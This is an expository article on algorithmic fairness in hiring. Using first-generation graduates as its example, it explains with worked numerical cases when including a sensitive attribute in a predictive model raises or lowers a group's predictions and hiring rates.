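# When Including a Sensitive Attribute Makes a Predictive Model Fairer: First-Generation Graduates, Grades and Hiring

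## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Employers, universities, lenders and hospitals use predictive models to help them choose among people. A predictive model is a formula, fitted to past cases, that uses facts available at the time of a decision (covariates) to estimate a future outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay or how well an applicant will do a job. Some of these facts are sensitive attributes, characteristics such as race, sex or family background on which unequal treatment raises moral or legal concern, though the law does not protect all of them. A blind model leaves out the sensitive attribute, and an aware model includes it. Researchers in computer science, economics and psychological testing have argued that the blind model can be the less fair of the two, even though leaving out the attribute seems an obvious way to make a model fair.

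In *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics*, a review of research on bias in the models that companies use, De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) make the case with a hiring example. An employer predicts job performance from educational data, including grade average. Some applicants are first-generation graduates, which roughly means that their parents did not complete a university degree, though definitions vary. These students tend to have fewer resources and face more barriers, so a first-generation graduate "with the same potential to succeed at future jobs" may finish with lower grades. A model without first-generation status as an input turns those lower grades into a lower prediction, but a model that includes it can correct for this, because the data may show that the link between grades and later performance "depends on this socioeconomic factor".

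But the review adds that access to the attribute may also lead a model to use it "in ways that compound previous disparities". If structural obstacles have made it harder for first-generation students to graduate, or to succeed in a first job, the model may associate first-generation status itself with poor performance. It would then predict worse performance for a first-generation applicant than for another with an otherwise identical file.

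De-Arteaga and colleagues give no data for either version. Trouble in a first job would produce the negative association they describe, but trouble in graduating might produce a positive one, since people who finish a degree against the odds could well be stronger than average. In both cases, an aware model picks up whatever difference between the groups the data contain, in either direction.

Another problem is that employers do not record job performance itself. They record a proxy, such as a manager's rating or a sales figure, which can differ from true performance by different amounts for different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) illustrate this with crime in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Models predict arrests because offences go unseen, and police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend separate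 models for separate groups when the relationship between covariate and outcome differs, but only if the outcome has been measured accurately. If managers underrate first-generation employees, a model that uses first-generation status will reproduce the underrating.

### Why leaving the attribute out does not settle the matter

Blindness offers less protection than it seems to, because other covariates, called proxies, carry the same information. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention students' postcodes and school districts, either of which can stand in for race. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, a founding paper of the field, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this redundant encoding and treat it as the standard way to defeat "fairness through blindness". In one of their examples, deleting a man's stated sexual preference from Facebook does little to hide it when it can be inferred from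 the stated preferences of his male friends.

The review's real-world case is Amazon's free same-day delivery. By April 2016 the company offered the service in 27 American metropolitan areas to members of Prime, its $99-a-year subscription. David Ingold and Spencer Soper of Bloomberg compared the delivery areas with census data. The Congressional Record's *The Disparate Implementation of Amazon.com's Prime Free Same-Day Delivery* (2016) reprints their article. In six large cities, the service left out mostly black ZIP codes to varying degrees. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live where it was available. In Boston, Amazon skipped Roxbury, a neighbourhood about 59 percent black, and served all the areas around it.

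Amazon answered that its data did not include race. It chose areas with many Prime members, close enough to a warehouse and within reach of willing couriers. Prime membership rises with income, so a rule built on it tends to favour richer districts. But income did not fully explain the choices, since some excluded areas had household incomes as high as areas that Amazon served. Distance did not fully explain them either. Chicago's South Side was supposedly too far from the Wisconsin warehouse, yet Oak Lawn, eight miles farther south and about 85 percent white, had the service. In Los Angeles, San Jose and Tampa, however, black residents were more likely than white residents to live in a covered area. Amazon kept its exact method secret, so outsiders could not tell which variable was responsible for the pattern of coverage.

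The case shows that a company can omit race and still produce a racial disparity, but not that including race would have helped. A model that predicted delivery profits from race as well as membership might have produced much the same map. The map changed because the company made a different decision about whom to serve. Fortune's *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas* (2016) reported in May that the company had promised to extend the service to every ZIP code in the 27 cities.

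### Two ways for the same grade to mean different things

The hiring example depends on grades and later job performance being related differently for first-generation graduates and everyone else. On a chart with grade average along the bottom and job performance up the side, the two groups would have different lines.

The lines may be parallel, with the first-generation line higher. One extra grade point then goes with the same gain in performance for both groups, but first-generation graduates do better than others with the same grades, by the same amount at every grade. A single line fitted to everybody will mostly run between the two, nearer to the larger group's line, so it underpredicts for first-generation graduates and slightly overpredicts for the rest. An aware model can correct this with a fixed adjustment for group membership.

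The lines may instead differ in steepness. Perhaps grades track ability closely among students who could study full time but only loosely among those who worked long hours alongside their courses. The first-generation line is then flatter, and a common line may underpredict for first-generation graduates with low grades and overpredict for those with high ones. A fixed adjustment cannot correct both errors, so the model needs an interaction, a term that lets the weight on grades differ by group.

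Psychologists who study tests have worked with this distinction for decades. Aguinis and Culpepper (2024), in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, trace the work back to a 1968 study of three colleges by Cleary. Most of the older studies found small differences in level and none in slope. They also found that a common equation overpredicted the college grades of Black students, the reverse of the direction in the hiring example. Aguinis and Culpepper dispute these findings. Earlier simulations by Aguinis and others indicated that the usual statistical procedure tends to miss differences in slope and to find overprediction where there may be none, and Aguinis and Culpepper found differences of both types in college admissions data. Other researchers still defend the older conclusion. These studies mostly concern test scores and race rather than university grades and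 family background, but they are reason enough not to assume the direction of the gap.

### What "fairer" can mean

Whether an aware model is fairer also depends on the sense of the word. Four senses matter here.

With equal selection rates, the employer hires the same share of first-generation applicants as of other applicants. Researchers call this statistical parity. American employment practice has a similar standard, the 80 percent rule, under which a large enough gap in selection rates creates a presumption of adverse impact. Statistical parity is easy to check because it requires only a list of applicants and offers. But it doesn't measure whether the people hired do well in the job, so an employer could satisfy it by picking first-generation applicants at random.

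Error rates are equal when the employer turns away the same share of each group's applicants who would have done well, and hires the same share of each group's applicants who would have done badly.

The third sense requires predictions to be right on average within each group, so that the model neither overpredicts nor underpredicts for first-generation graduates as a whole. Calibration is a stricter version that requires this at every level of the score, so applicants with the same predicted performance go on to perform equally well on average, whatever their background. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) notes that calibration is a widely accepted standard in educational and psychological testing. It also distinguishes calibration from predictive parity, which compares only the people above a cut-off. Calibrated scores can fail to satisfy predictive parity, for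 instance when one group's candidates above the cut-off are mostly just over it and the other's are far above it.

The last idea is correct ranking within each group, which means that of two first-generation applicants, the one who would do the job better gets the higher prediction. Corbett-Davies and Goel show why being right on average is not enough. Suppose a bank scores borrowers by neighbourhood alone, and black and white borrowers in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates. The scores are calibrated, but the bank still refuses creditworthy people who live in risky areas. Adding the sensitive attribute does not always improve the ranking within groups. If grades are the only other covariate, and higher grades go with better performance in both groups, adding the attribute changes only how members of one group rank against members of the other.

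A change can improve a model in one of these senses and worsen it in another. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that women typically commit fewer later violent crimes than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. Wisconsin and other jurisdictions therefore turned to sex-specific tools. These make predictions right on average for both sexes, but they lower women's scores and raise men's. If men already scored higher, this widens the gap between the shares of men and women above a fixed cut-off. In the hiring example, correcting for a grade penalty makes the predictions more accurate and raises the selection rate of first-generation applicants. Where first-generation graduates perform worse than others with the same grade, including first-generation status in the model also improves accuracy but lowers their selection rate.

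Better engineering cannot remove the conflict either, because equal selection rates, equal error rates and predictive parity are, under general conditions, mathematically incompatible when the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States. Its critics showed that it wrongly flagged black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones, and its developer correctly replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

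### Outcomes that nobody sees

All of these senses except equal selection rates require data on outcomes, which are available only for some people. An employer finds out how its hires performed but not how the applicants it rejected would have done. This is selective observation, which researchers usually call selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits that term to work on bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. A judge who detains a defendant cannot learn whether that defendant would have offended if released. Banks face the same gap with the loans they refuse. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of screening job applications, the researchers had demographic data on every applicant but knew about offers and hires only for applicants the firm had interviewed. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes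 that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that never occur. A rejected applicant's performance in the job is of the second kind.

The gap can mislead an aware model in particular. If interviewers have long held first-generation applicants to a higher standard on qualities that no file records, the few they hired will be unusually good. First-generation graduates will then appear to outperform their grades by a wide margin, and a model built on data about these hires will overpredict for the next, less filtered group of first-generation applicants. Dwork and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a firm selects members of a group at random instead of looking for the qualified ones and so builds a bad track record for the whole group. More data of the same sort does not help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a study of models whose use changes the population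 they predict, gives a toy example in which every accepted person turns out well. Refitting on accepted people alone then pushes the model's one coefficient to its upper limit, because the data contain no bad outcomes.

### From computer science to economics

The argument in the 2022 review has two main sources, both of which it cites. Dwork and colleagues imagine a group whose most talented students go into science and engineering and whose less talented ones go into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An organisation that looks for talent among finance students will pick the wrong members of that group, even if it selects from both groups at equal rates. On the chart, the slopes differ so much that one line rises where the other falls, and a blind model gets even the ranking within the group wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, in a passage closer to the first-generation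 case, they write that one rationale for affirmative action is that ordinary measures miss potential that unequal resources have left undeveloped. This differs somewhat from the claim about hiring, because undeveloped potential may lead to weaker job performance as well as lower grades.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) make the economists' version of the argument in *Algorithmic Fairness*, using college admissions as their example. They argue that a preference for fairness should change how a decision-maker uses predictions, for example through different thresholds for different groups, but not the predictions themselves. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) also want the most accurate estimates available, with sensitive attributes included, but they usually start from a single threshold for everyone. In *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019)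 add an example similar to that of the graduate's grades. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race, only a model that includes race can adjust for the fact that those students earn better college grades than their letters suggest.

The economists' advice assumes that someone carries out the second step, adjusting the hiring threshold. Where first-generation graduates do perform worse than other graduates with the same grade, the aware model will correctly predict lower performance for them. An employer who cares about equity can then lower the threshold for that group. An employer who uses the more accurate predictions but keeps one threshold for everyone will hire fewer first-generation graduates than with the blind model, which is the harm De-Arteaga and colleagues warn about.

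## The first-generation graduate example in numbers

Simple algebra shows whether an aware model raises or lowers the prediction for a first-generation applicant. Economists have used it since the 1970s to study statistical discrimination, in which employers who bear no ill will towards any group rely on group averages because they know too little about each applicant. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) sets out the algebra for an employer who sees a test score and an applicant's skin colour. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) gives roughly the form used here. The numbers in the example are invented, and only data on real students can show whether first-generation graduates resemble it.

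### From a grade to a prediction

Call an applicant's potential q, meaning how well he or she would do the job. Within each group, potential follows a bell curve around a group mean, m. The unit throughout is one standard deviation of potential, so about two thirds of a group lie within one unit of its mean. The employer cannot see q. It sees a grade average, s, on the same scale:

s = q + b + noise

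The noise is anything that moves one person's grades up or down at random, such as luck, illness or an easy choice of courses. The term b shifts the grades of a whole group. It is zero for graduates whose parents have degrees and −0.3 for first-generation graduates, so first-generation graduates' grades are on average 0.3 lower than those of other graduates with the same potential. This gap is the grade penalty.

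A very good grade is usually part ability and part good luck, so the best guess about a person's potential lies somewhere between the grade and the group mean. With bell curves throughout, the best prediction is

E[q | s, group] = (1 − L)m + L(s − b)

The left side is the average potential of people in that group with that grade. L, which psychologists call reliability, is the share of the variation in grades within a group that reflects potential rather than noise. If L were 1, the employer could rely on the grade alone after adding back the penalty. If L were 0, grades would be uninformative and everyone in a group would get the same prediction, the group mean.

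If L is 0.6 and both groups have a mean potential of zero, an applicant with graduate parents and a grade of 1.0 gets a prediction of 0.6. For a first-generation applicant with the same grade, the employer adds back the penalty to get 1.3, then multiplies by 0.6 to get 0.78.

### Three quantities

The difference between those two predictions, 0.18, would be the same at any other grade. Subtracting one group's formula from the other's leaves only the means and the shifts, and the grade drops out. For a first-generation applicant compared with another applicant who has the same grade,

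difference in prediction = L × grade penalty − (1 − L) × average gap − rating bias

The average gap is how far the mean potential of first-generation graduates is below that of other graduates. The rating bias arises because the employer fits its model to managers' ratings. If managers mark first-generation employees down by the same amount at every grade, that full amount passes into the prediction.

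With a penalty of 0.3, no gap between the group averages and no rating bias, the first-generation applicant's prediction is higher by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A gap of 0.45 between the averages reduces that difference by 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18, so the two applicants get the same prediction. With a gap of 0.6, the first-generation applicant's prediction is 0.06 lower. If the averages are equal but there is a rating bias of 0.2, it is 0.02 lower.

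The hopeful and worrying parts of the example in De-Arteaga and colleagues' review are therefore terms in the same formula. Phelps was mainly interested in the average gap. The employer in his model believes that growing up black is a social disadvantage, and so expects less of a black applicant than of a white one with the same score. Aigner and Cain write in a footnote that if a test marks one group down by a constant amount, a simple adjustment makes the scores comparable again, and the bias is "inconsequential". That is true for an employer who knows each applicant's group and the size of the penalty, but a blind model has neither piece of information.

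### The break-even point

Including first-generation status raises the group's predictions as long as

L × grade penalty > (1 − L) × average gap + rating bias

With L at 0.6 and fair ratings, the advantage remains only if the average gap is less than one and a half times the penalty. This limit depends heavily on how informative the grades are. With a penalty of 0.3, a gap of 1.2 would cancel the advantage if L were 0.8, but a gap of 0.2 would be enough if L were 0.4.

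The condition is easier to interpret if the two applicants have the same potential instead of the same grade. Under the blind model, the first-generation applicant's grade is on average 0.3 lower, so the prediction is about 0.18 lower. The aware model corrects for this but pulls each applicant's prediction towards their own group's mean. When the group means differ by 0.6, this puts the first-generation applicant's prediction 0.24 below that of an equally able competitor. Adding the attribute therefore replaces a handicap from grades with one from the group average, and the two are equal at break-even.

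Aigner and Cain worked out this second handicap and called it "profoundly disturbing", but they did not consider it economic discrimination because each group's average pay matches its average productivity. Phelps was more critical, writing that discrimination is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical".

Economists have two main accounts of where the average gap comes from. In their survey *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (2010), Fang and Moro contrast Phelps, who takes the difference between groups as given, with Arrow, who in 1973 derived it from employers' beliefs. In Arrow's account, workers decide whether to pay for training. If employers expect few skilled workers in a group, its members earn less from training, so fewer of them train and the belief comes true. Perfectly accurate data would then show a real gap, and an aware model would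 carry it into the next round of hiring.

In the example, leaving the attribute out prevents the pull towards the group mean because the blind model has only the grade. With more covariates, the pull may remain. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (Reich, 2021) shows that when the other covariates together explain the average difference between groups, a blind model's predictions still centre on each group's own mean. Reich predicted which American adults would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills in every month of 2014, using only their assets, debts and income. Among people who did pay every month, those with no more than a high school education were less likely to be classed as creditworthy, whatever the cut-off. A hiring model that included school, postcode and work history could treat first-generation applicants in the same way.

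### Hiring 200 people out of 1,000

Suppose 1,000 people, 300 of them first-generation graduates, apply for 200 jobs. The two groups have equal mean potential, the grade penalty is 0.3, L is 0.6 and the ratings are fair.

A blind model's prediction rises with the grade, so it selects the 200 people with the highest grades, everyone above about 1.0. That includes 47 first-generation applicants (15.6 percent) and 153 others (21.9 percent). The first-generation selection rate is 72 percent of the rate for the others, which would fail the 80 percent rule. The aware model selects 20 percent of each group, or 60 first-generation applicants and 140 others.

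Under the blind model, first-generation applicants effectively need higher predicted potential than others to be hired. The lowest predicted potential among those hired is 0.78 for first-generation applicants and 0.60 for others. Under the aware model, the cutoff is 0.65 for everyone. Switching to the aware model replaces 13 of the other applicants, whose predicted potential averages about 0.63, with 13 first-generation applicants, who average about 0.72.

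The employer gains little from switching to the aware model. The mean potential of the people hired rises from 1.0785 to 1.0843, because only 13 of the 200 change and all of them were close to the cutoff. The switch matters much more for individual applicants. Among applicants with a potential of 1.5, roughly the top 7 percent of either group, 60 percent of first-generation graduates and 73 percent of the others get a job under the blind model. Under the aware model, 69 percent of both groups do.

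The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes Bohren, Hull and Imas's distinction between direct and systemic discrimination, which fits the blind model well. A hiring manager who treats people with the same evaluation alike does not discriminate directly, but the process as a whole can still be discriminatory if something went wrong before the evaluation reached the manager. In the example, the blind employer treats equal grades equally, and the unfairness lies in the grades.

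Equal means are the most favourable case. The table gives the share of each group hired under the four sets of assumptions above. In every case, 30 percent of applicants are first-generation and 20 percent of all applicants are hired.

| Assumptions | Difference in aware prediction at the same grade | Hired by blind model: first-generation / others | Hired by aware model: first-generation / others |
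|---|---|---|---|
| Grade penalty 0.3 only | +0.18 | 15.6% / 21.9% | 20.0% / 20.0% |
| Penalty 0.3, average gap 0.45 | 0 | 10.0% / 24.3% | 10.0% / 24.3% |
| Penalty 0.3, average gap 0.6 | −0.06 | 8.5% / 24.9% | 7.5% / 25.3% |
| Penalty 0.3, rating bias 0.2 | −0.02 | 15.6% / 21.9% | 15.2% / 22.1% |

With an average gap of 0.6, the aware model hires fewer first-generation applicants than the blind one, even though the grade penalty is still there. With a rating bias of 0.2, first-generation applicants are exactly as good as the others and should be hired at a rate of 20 percent, but the aware model hires slightly fewer of them than a ranking by grades alone.

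Stronger competition widens the relative gap between the groups. If the employer hired only the top 1 percent on grades, in the case with only a penalty, it would take 0.62 percent of first-generation applicants and 1.16 percent of the others, so the first-generation rate would drop from 72 percent of the other rate to 53 percent. Zhu and Ryzhov (2022) examine the general problem in *Optimal data-driven hiring with equity for underrepresented groups*. When many people compete for one job, the outcome depends on the extreme values in each group rather than on its typical members, so a small disparity between groups can grow very large.

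Zhu and Ryzhov go further than the economists and regard ranking by predicted performance as unfair even when the predictions are right. In their model, group membership has no effect on performance once the employer knows an applicant's qualifications, so adding it would not change the prediction. They use it in the decision instead, choosing the best-performing policy whose outcome is statistically independent of group. When the groups have equal means and equally reliable grades, the aware model in the example already gives them the same chance, so the two approaches differ only when one of those conditions fails.

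### When one group's grades are noisier

So far L has been the same for everyone. Now suppose grades are less informative about first-generation graduates, which flattens their line on the chart of grades and performance. L is 0.4 for them and still 0.6 for the rest, with equal means and the same penalty of 0.3.

The difference in prediction now depends on the grade. The prediction is 0.4 × (s + 0.3) for a first-generation applicant and 0.6 × s for anyone else, so the first-generation applicant has the higher prediction at grades below 0.6 and the lower one at grades above it. Phelps noticed the same pattern in his own model, where less reliable scores for black applicants lead an employer to favour them at low scores and white applicants at high ones.

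Employers hire the top applicants, so high grades matter most. Under the blind model in this case, the employer hires 19.3 percent of first-generation applicants and 20.3 percent of the others. Noise spreads first-generation grades more widely, so some of these applicants clear the cut-off by luck. The aware model gives less weight to a high first-generation grade, and the employer hires only 16.6 percent of the group, against 21.4 percent of the others. Including the attribute therefore reduces first-generation hiring, even though the group faces a real grade penalty, has the same average potential and receives fair ratings. The employer gains almost nothing, as the mean potential of those hired rises only from about 1.026 to 1.028.

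Strong first-generation candidates lose the most under the aware model. At a potential of 1.5, 49 percent of them get a job, compared with 72 percent of equally able competitors. Under the blind model, the figures would have been 54 percent and 70 percent. At a potential of −0.5, first-generation applicants do slightly better than others under the aware model, with a chance of about 5 percent against 3 percent. The employer can't tell strong first-generation candidates from average ones, so it rates them all closer to the middle.

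Aigner and Cain credit the point about hiring from the top to the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. They illustrate it with an extreme case in which a test measures white workers' ability perfectly and black workers' ability not at all, and employers hire only those predicted to be above average. Half the white workers then qualify and none of the black workers do, though the two groups are equally able. They consider this more relevant to college admissions than to most jobs. Fang and Moro describe a model by Cornell and Welch in which applicants from the dominant group can send employers more signals of their ability. As the number of candidates per job grows, the probability that the dominant group fills every job approaches one.

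Noise can also create an average gap where there was none. In a model by Lundberg and Startz that Fang and Moro describe, workers choose how much to invest in their own skills, and the best amount is proportional to L. With the values above, first-generation graduates would invest two thirds as much as others, because employers would reward them less for the same improvement.

Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, prove the general result for a selective college that uses several pieces of information about each applicant. A college that knows each applicant's group can fully correct for a constant penalty, but not for a difference in noise. The group with noisier records is under-represented among those admitted, its strongest members have a lower chance of admission than equally strong members of the other group,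 and its admitted members are less able on average. The same happens in the example, where the first-generation graduates hired by the aware model have an average potential of 0.95, compared with 1.05 for the other hires.

An employer could hire 20 percent of each group. In the example, this barely lowers the mean potential of those hired, from 1.028 to 1.025. But a strong first-generation candidate with a potential of 1.5 would still have only a 55 percent chance of being hired, against 69 percent for an equally able candidate from the other group. Garg and colleagues make the same point about affirmative action, which can raise the number of disadvantaged students admitted without helping a college find the most qualified among them.

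The employer does better by collecting more information. If it adds a work test that is as informative about everybody as grades are about applicants with graduate parents, the aware model hires 19.2 percent of first-generation applicants and 20.3 percent of the others. The strong first-generation candidate's chance of being hired rises from 49 to 75 percent, and the competitor's from 72 to 83. The mean potential of all those hired rises from 1.03 to 1.20. Reich calls this strategy "Affirmative Information". Reich also proves that when one group has fewer qualified members, a decision-maker can give qualified people from both groups the same chance only by over-selecting from that group or predicting its outcomes more accurately.

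The extra test helps only those who can take it. Garg and colleagues model colleges that require a test that some disadvantaged students cannot take, and find that the requirement can either help or hurt the group, depending on how many are shut out. The test's usefulness also depends on whether colleges may use group identity. *Algorithm Design* (2021) considers a designer of admissions rules who decides what information an admissions office sees. If the office may not use group identity, a designer who cares enough about fairness may prefer to remove test scores altogether. If the office may use it, the designer can release the scores differently for each group, for example by reporting them only for standout disadvantaged students.

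### What data could show the penalty, and what ratings cannot

An employer that only wants good predictions can fit performance on grades and first-generation status and use the combined effect of the three quantities, without measuring each one. It needs to measure the grade penalty separately if it wants to know whether the grades are unfair, or to tell a university that they are.

Given a fair measure of performance, the grade penalty equals the average difference in grades between the groups minus the average difference in performance. If first-generation graduates' grades are 0.3 lower on average and they perform just as well, the penalty is 0.3. If they perform 0.2 worse on the same scale, the penalty is 0.1.

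The employer has to put grades and performance on one scale, and a single noisy measure of performance is not enough to set that scale. Two measures with independent errors, such as results from separate years, would let the employer estimate how much of the variation in performance is lasting. The averages must also cover applicants in general, but the employer sees performance only for the people it hired. If it hired strictly on grades, it can compare employees who have the same grade, since the grade alone decided who got in, and extend the lines to applicants it turned away. This does not work if interviewers also relied on their own impressions.

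Rating bias is a harder problem. Suppose that in Firm A, first-generation graduates face a grade penalty of 0.3, have the same potential as others, and get ratings 0.2 too low. In Firm B, the grade penalty is only 0.1, first-generation graduates perform 0.2 worse on average, and the ratings are fair. In both firms, first-generation graduates' grades are 0.3 lower and their ratings 0.2 lower on average, and a first-generation employee has a rating 0.02 below that of a colleague with the same grade. The spread of grades and ratings within each group is also the same in both firms. Collecting more ratings would therefore not help anyone tell the firms apart, but the right adjustment at a given grade is +0.18 in Firm A and −0.02 in Firm B.

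To separate them, an employer needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as counted output or work samples marked by someone who does not know who produced them. Ratings from several managers would show how much the managers disagree, but a bias they all share would remain in the average. Sales and output can also be biased if managers give first-generation employees worse territories or tasks.

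This weakens an argument Aigner and Cain rely on. They doubt that employers can underestimate a group for long, since competitors with better judgement would hire its members and drive the mistaken firms out of business. They assume that an employer can measure a worker's true productivity by evaluating performance after hiring. If that evaluation is biased in the same way, the employer's records will appear to support its mistaken estimate, and a competitor whose managers share the bias will have no better information.

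Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) propose in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that a model trained on a flawed outcome should leave out a covariate if, given the others in the model, it is related to the recorded outcome in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. At Firm A, first-generation graduates perform better than other graduates with the same grade but get slightly worse ratings, so by this rule the firm should leave first-generation status out of its model. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the usual technical fixes, such as training a model under a fairness constraint, may mislead here because most rely on the recorded outcome being the true one.

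The rule does not catch every case. Suppose the true difference at a given grade is −0.06, as with the average gap of 0.6, and managers also mark the group down by 0.2. The two relationships now have the same sign, so the rule gives no reason to drop the attribute. But the aware model places a first-generation applicant 0.26 below another applicant with the same grade, when the true difference is only 0.06. The blind model places them level, which is much closer. As long as both models weight grades correctly, the aware model compares the two groups better only if the rating bias is smaller than the true difference at a given grade. With a true difference of 0.18 and a rating bias of 0.1, for example, including the attribute would still move first-generation applicants 0.08 in the right direction.

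## Ways to put the attribute into a model, and when a group is left worse off

The aware models in the hiring example used the exact line for each group. A real employer has to choose a form for the model and then estimate those lines from its records. The form determines which errors the model can correct, and a poor choice can give first-generation graduates worse predictions than a blind model would.

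### A shift in level

The simplest way to add the attribute is an indicator, a variable equal to 1 for first-generation graduates and 0 for everyone else:

prediction = a + b × grade + c × indicator

The weight c is a fixed adjustment, which suits groups whose lines are parallel, because both groups share the weight b on grades. In the hiring example with only a grade penalty, an employer with enough data would find that a is 0, b is 0.6 and c is 0.18, and every prediction would be right. A blind model has to use one line for both groups. If 30 percent of the graduates in the data are first-generation, that line is 0.053 + 0.593 × grade. It predicts 0.65 for everyone with a grade of 1.0, when the right figures are 0.78 for first-generation graduates and 0.60 for the others.

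An indicator can correct the kind of error seen in recidivism scores, which estimate the chance that someone will offend again. American probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) for people under federal supervision. Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp tested it on men and women in a 2016 article. According to the summary in Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, the PCRA strongly predicts arrests for both sexes but overestimates women's likelihood of reoffending. Subtracting a fixed amount from women's scores would lower them while preserving the useful information about which women are riskier than others.

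A model can include an attribute and still give it the wrong weight. The PCRA counts age as a risk factor, yet a 2017 study by the same three researchers found that its scores overestimate reoffending among older people and underestimate it among younger people. The designers may have given age too few points, or the population may have changed since.

An indicator alone also assumes that the other variables have the same relationship to the outcome in both groups. The New Zealand Department of Corrections' *Women offenders* raises this problem for recidivism, noting that even if an existing tool works for women, a given risk factor may matter more or less for them than for men.

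### Letting the weight on grades differ

An interaction adds the product of the two variables:

prediction = a + b × grade + c × indicator + d × grade × indicator

The example with noisier grades needs the extra term because the right prediction is 0.12 + 0.4 × grade for first-generation applicants and 0.6 × grade for the others.

An employer that uses only an indicator in this case gets a shared weight of 0.52 on grades and a bonus of 0.16 for first-generation applicants at every grade. This model has a lower average squared error than the blind model for both groups. But at a grade of 2.0, the right prediction for a first-generation applicant is 0.92, the blind model predicts 1.08, and the model with the indicator predicts 1.20. The bonus is about right for middling grades, but applicants with top grades, the ones the employer hires, get it too.

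The table compares the models when 1,000 people apply for 200 jobs. Each cell gives the share of first-generation applicants hired, the share of other applicants hired, and the average potential of everyone hired.

| Model | Grade penalty only | Penalty, and noisier first-generation grades |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 15.6% / 21.9%; 1.078 | 19.3% / 20.3%; 1.026 |
| Indicator | 20.0% / 20.0%; 1.084 | 23.3% / 18.6%; 1.016 |
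| Indicator and interaction | 20.0% / 20.0%; 1.084 | 16.6% / 21.4%; 1.028 |

In the noisier case, the indicator alone raises first-generation hiring while the full model lowers it, even though both models use family background and are built from the same records. The employer using only the indicator also hires slightly weaker people than the employer that ignores family background.

Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating an indicator. If the employer had hired its 200 people strictly on grades, it would have about 58 first-generation employees and 142 others, all with fairly high grades. A slope is hard to estimate from such a narrow range of grades. The true gap between the two groups' slopes is 0.2, but even with perfect measures of performance, the employer's estimate of it would have a standard error of about 0.16, and a conventional significance test would detect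 the gap less than one time in four.

### Opposite patterns

*Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) gives an example in which a blind model fails one group badly. Group A has 604 people and group B has 600, and two yes-or-no covariates divide each group into four types of equal size. In hiring, the covariates could be two lines on a CV, and the outcome could be whether someone does well in the job.

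In group A, 50 of the 151 people with neither line on their CV do well, compared with 101 of the 151 in each of the other types. The pattern is reversed in group B, where 100 of the 150 people with neither line do well, compared with 50 of the 150 in each of the other types.

A blind model is fitted only to the totals for both groups combined. Among people with neither line, 150 do well and 151 do badly, so it predicts failure. In each other type, 151 do well and 150 do badly, so it predicts success. Group A has one more person of each type than group B, so every prediction matches the more common outcome in A. The model is wrong about 200 people in A, or 33 percent, and 400 in B, or 67 percent. Separate models would be wrong about 200 people in each group. A blind model required to be equally accurate for both groups would be wrong about half of each.

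Adding an indicator for group membership does not fix this. Suppose the model adds up points for each CV line and for group membership, and predicts success when the total is above a cut-off. Each line has to count for the same number of points in both groups, though the lines are a good sign in A and a bad one in B. The most accurate model of this kind scores the lines according to A's pattern and deducts so many points for belonging to B that nobody in B passes. This makes the predictions for B more accurate than they were without the indicator, but they are still wrong for the 250 people in B who do well, 42 percent of the group.

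Ustun and colleagues also give a more extreme example, in which one covariate predicts the outcome perfectly but in opposite directions for the two groups, so its weight would have to be positive for one group and negative for the other. With 50 people in each combination of group and covariate, the best linear model with a group indicator classifies everyone in one group correctly but misclassifies half of the other. Training a separate model for each group eliminates the errors.

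Higher grades are unlikely to predict worse job performance among first-generation graduates. But other items in an applicant's file could come close to predicting better performance in one group and worse in another. For example, long hours of paid work during term might indicate stamina in a student who had to earn a living and weak interest in the degree in one who did not.

### Separate models and borrowed data

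Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, use the term "cost of coupling" for the accuracy that a single model can lose compared with one model per group. They prove that for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size, this loss is at least 25 percentage points in the worst case, even when group membership is an input.

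Their remedy is to train a separate model on each group's records. With grades as the only covariate, this gives the same two lines as an interaction between group and grades, and with twenty covariates it lets all twenty weights differ between groups.

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues also separate prediction from the choice of how many people to accept. For each group, their procedure produces a series of classifiers that accept different numbers of its members. It then picks one classifier per group to minimise a joint loss, a formula for how much accuracy the user would give up for, say, equal selection rates. An employer could compare hiring the 47, 60 or 75 first-generation applicants whom the first-generation model ranks highest. They warn that a badly chosen joint loss could be used to discriminate, and that some jurisdictions forbid group-specific weights in hiring.

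Fitting a separate model to each group ignores whatever the groups have in common. A firm with 58 first-generation employees cannot reliably estimate twenty weights from their records alone. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues therefore add transfer learning, which uses other groups' data to help fit the small group's model. In a simple version, each first-generation record counts fully and every other record counts for a fraction, such as a tenth. A fraction of zero gives a separate model, and a fraction of one gives the blind model. The firm can try several fractions and keep the one whose model best predicts the performance of first-generation employees left out of the fitting.

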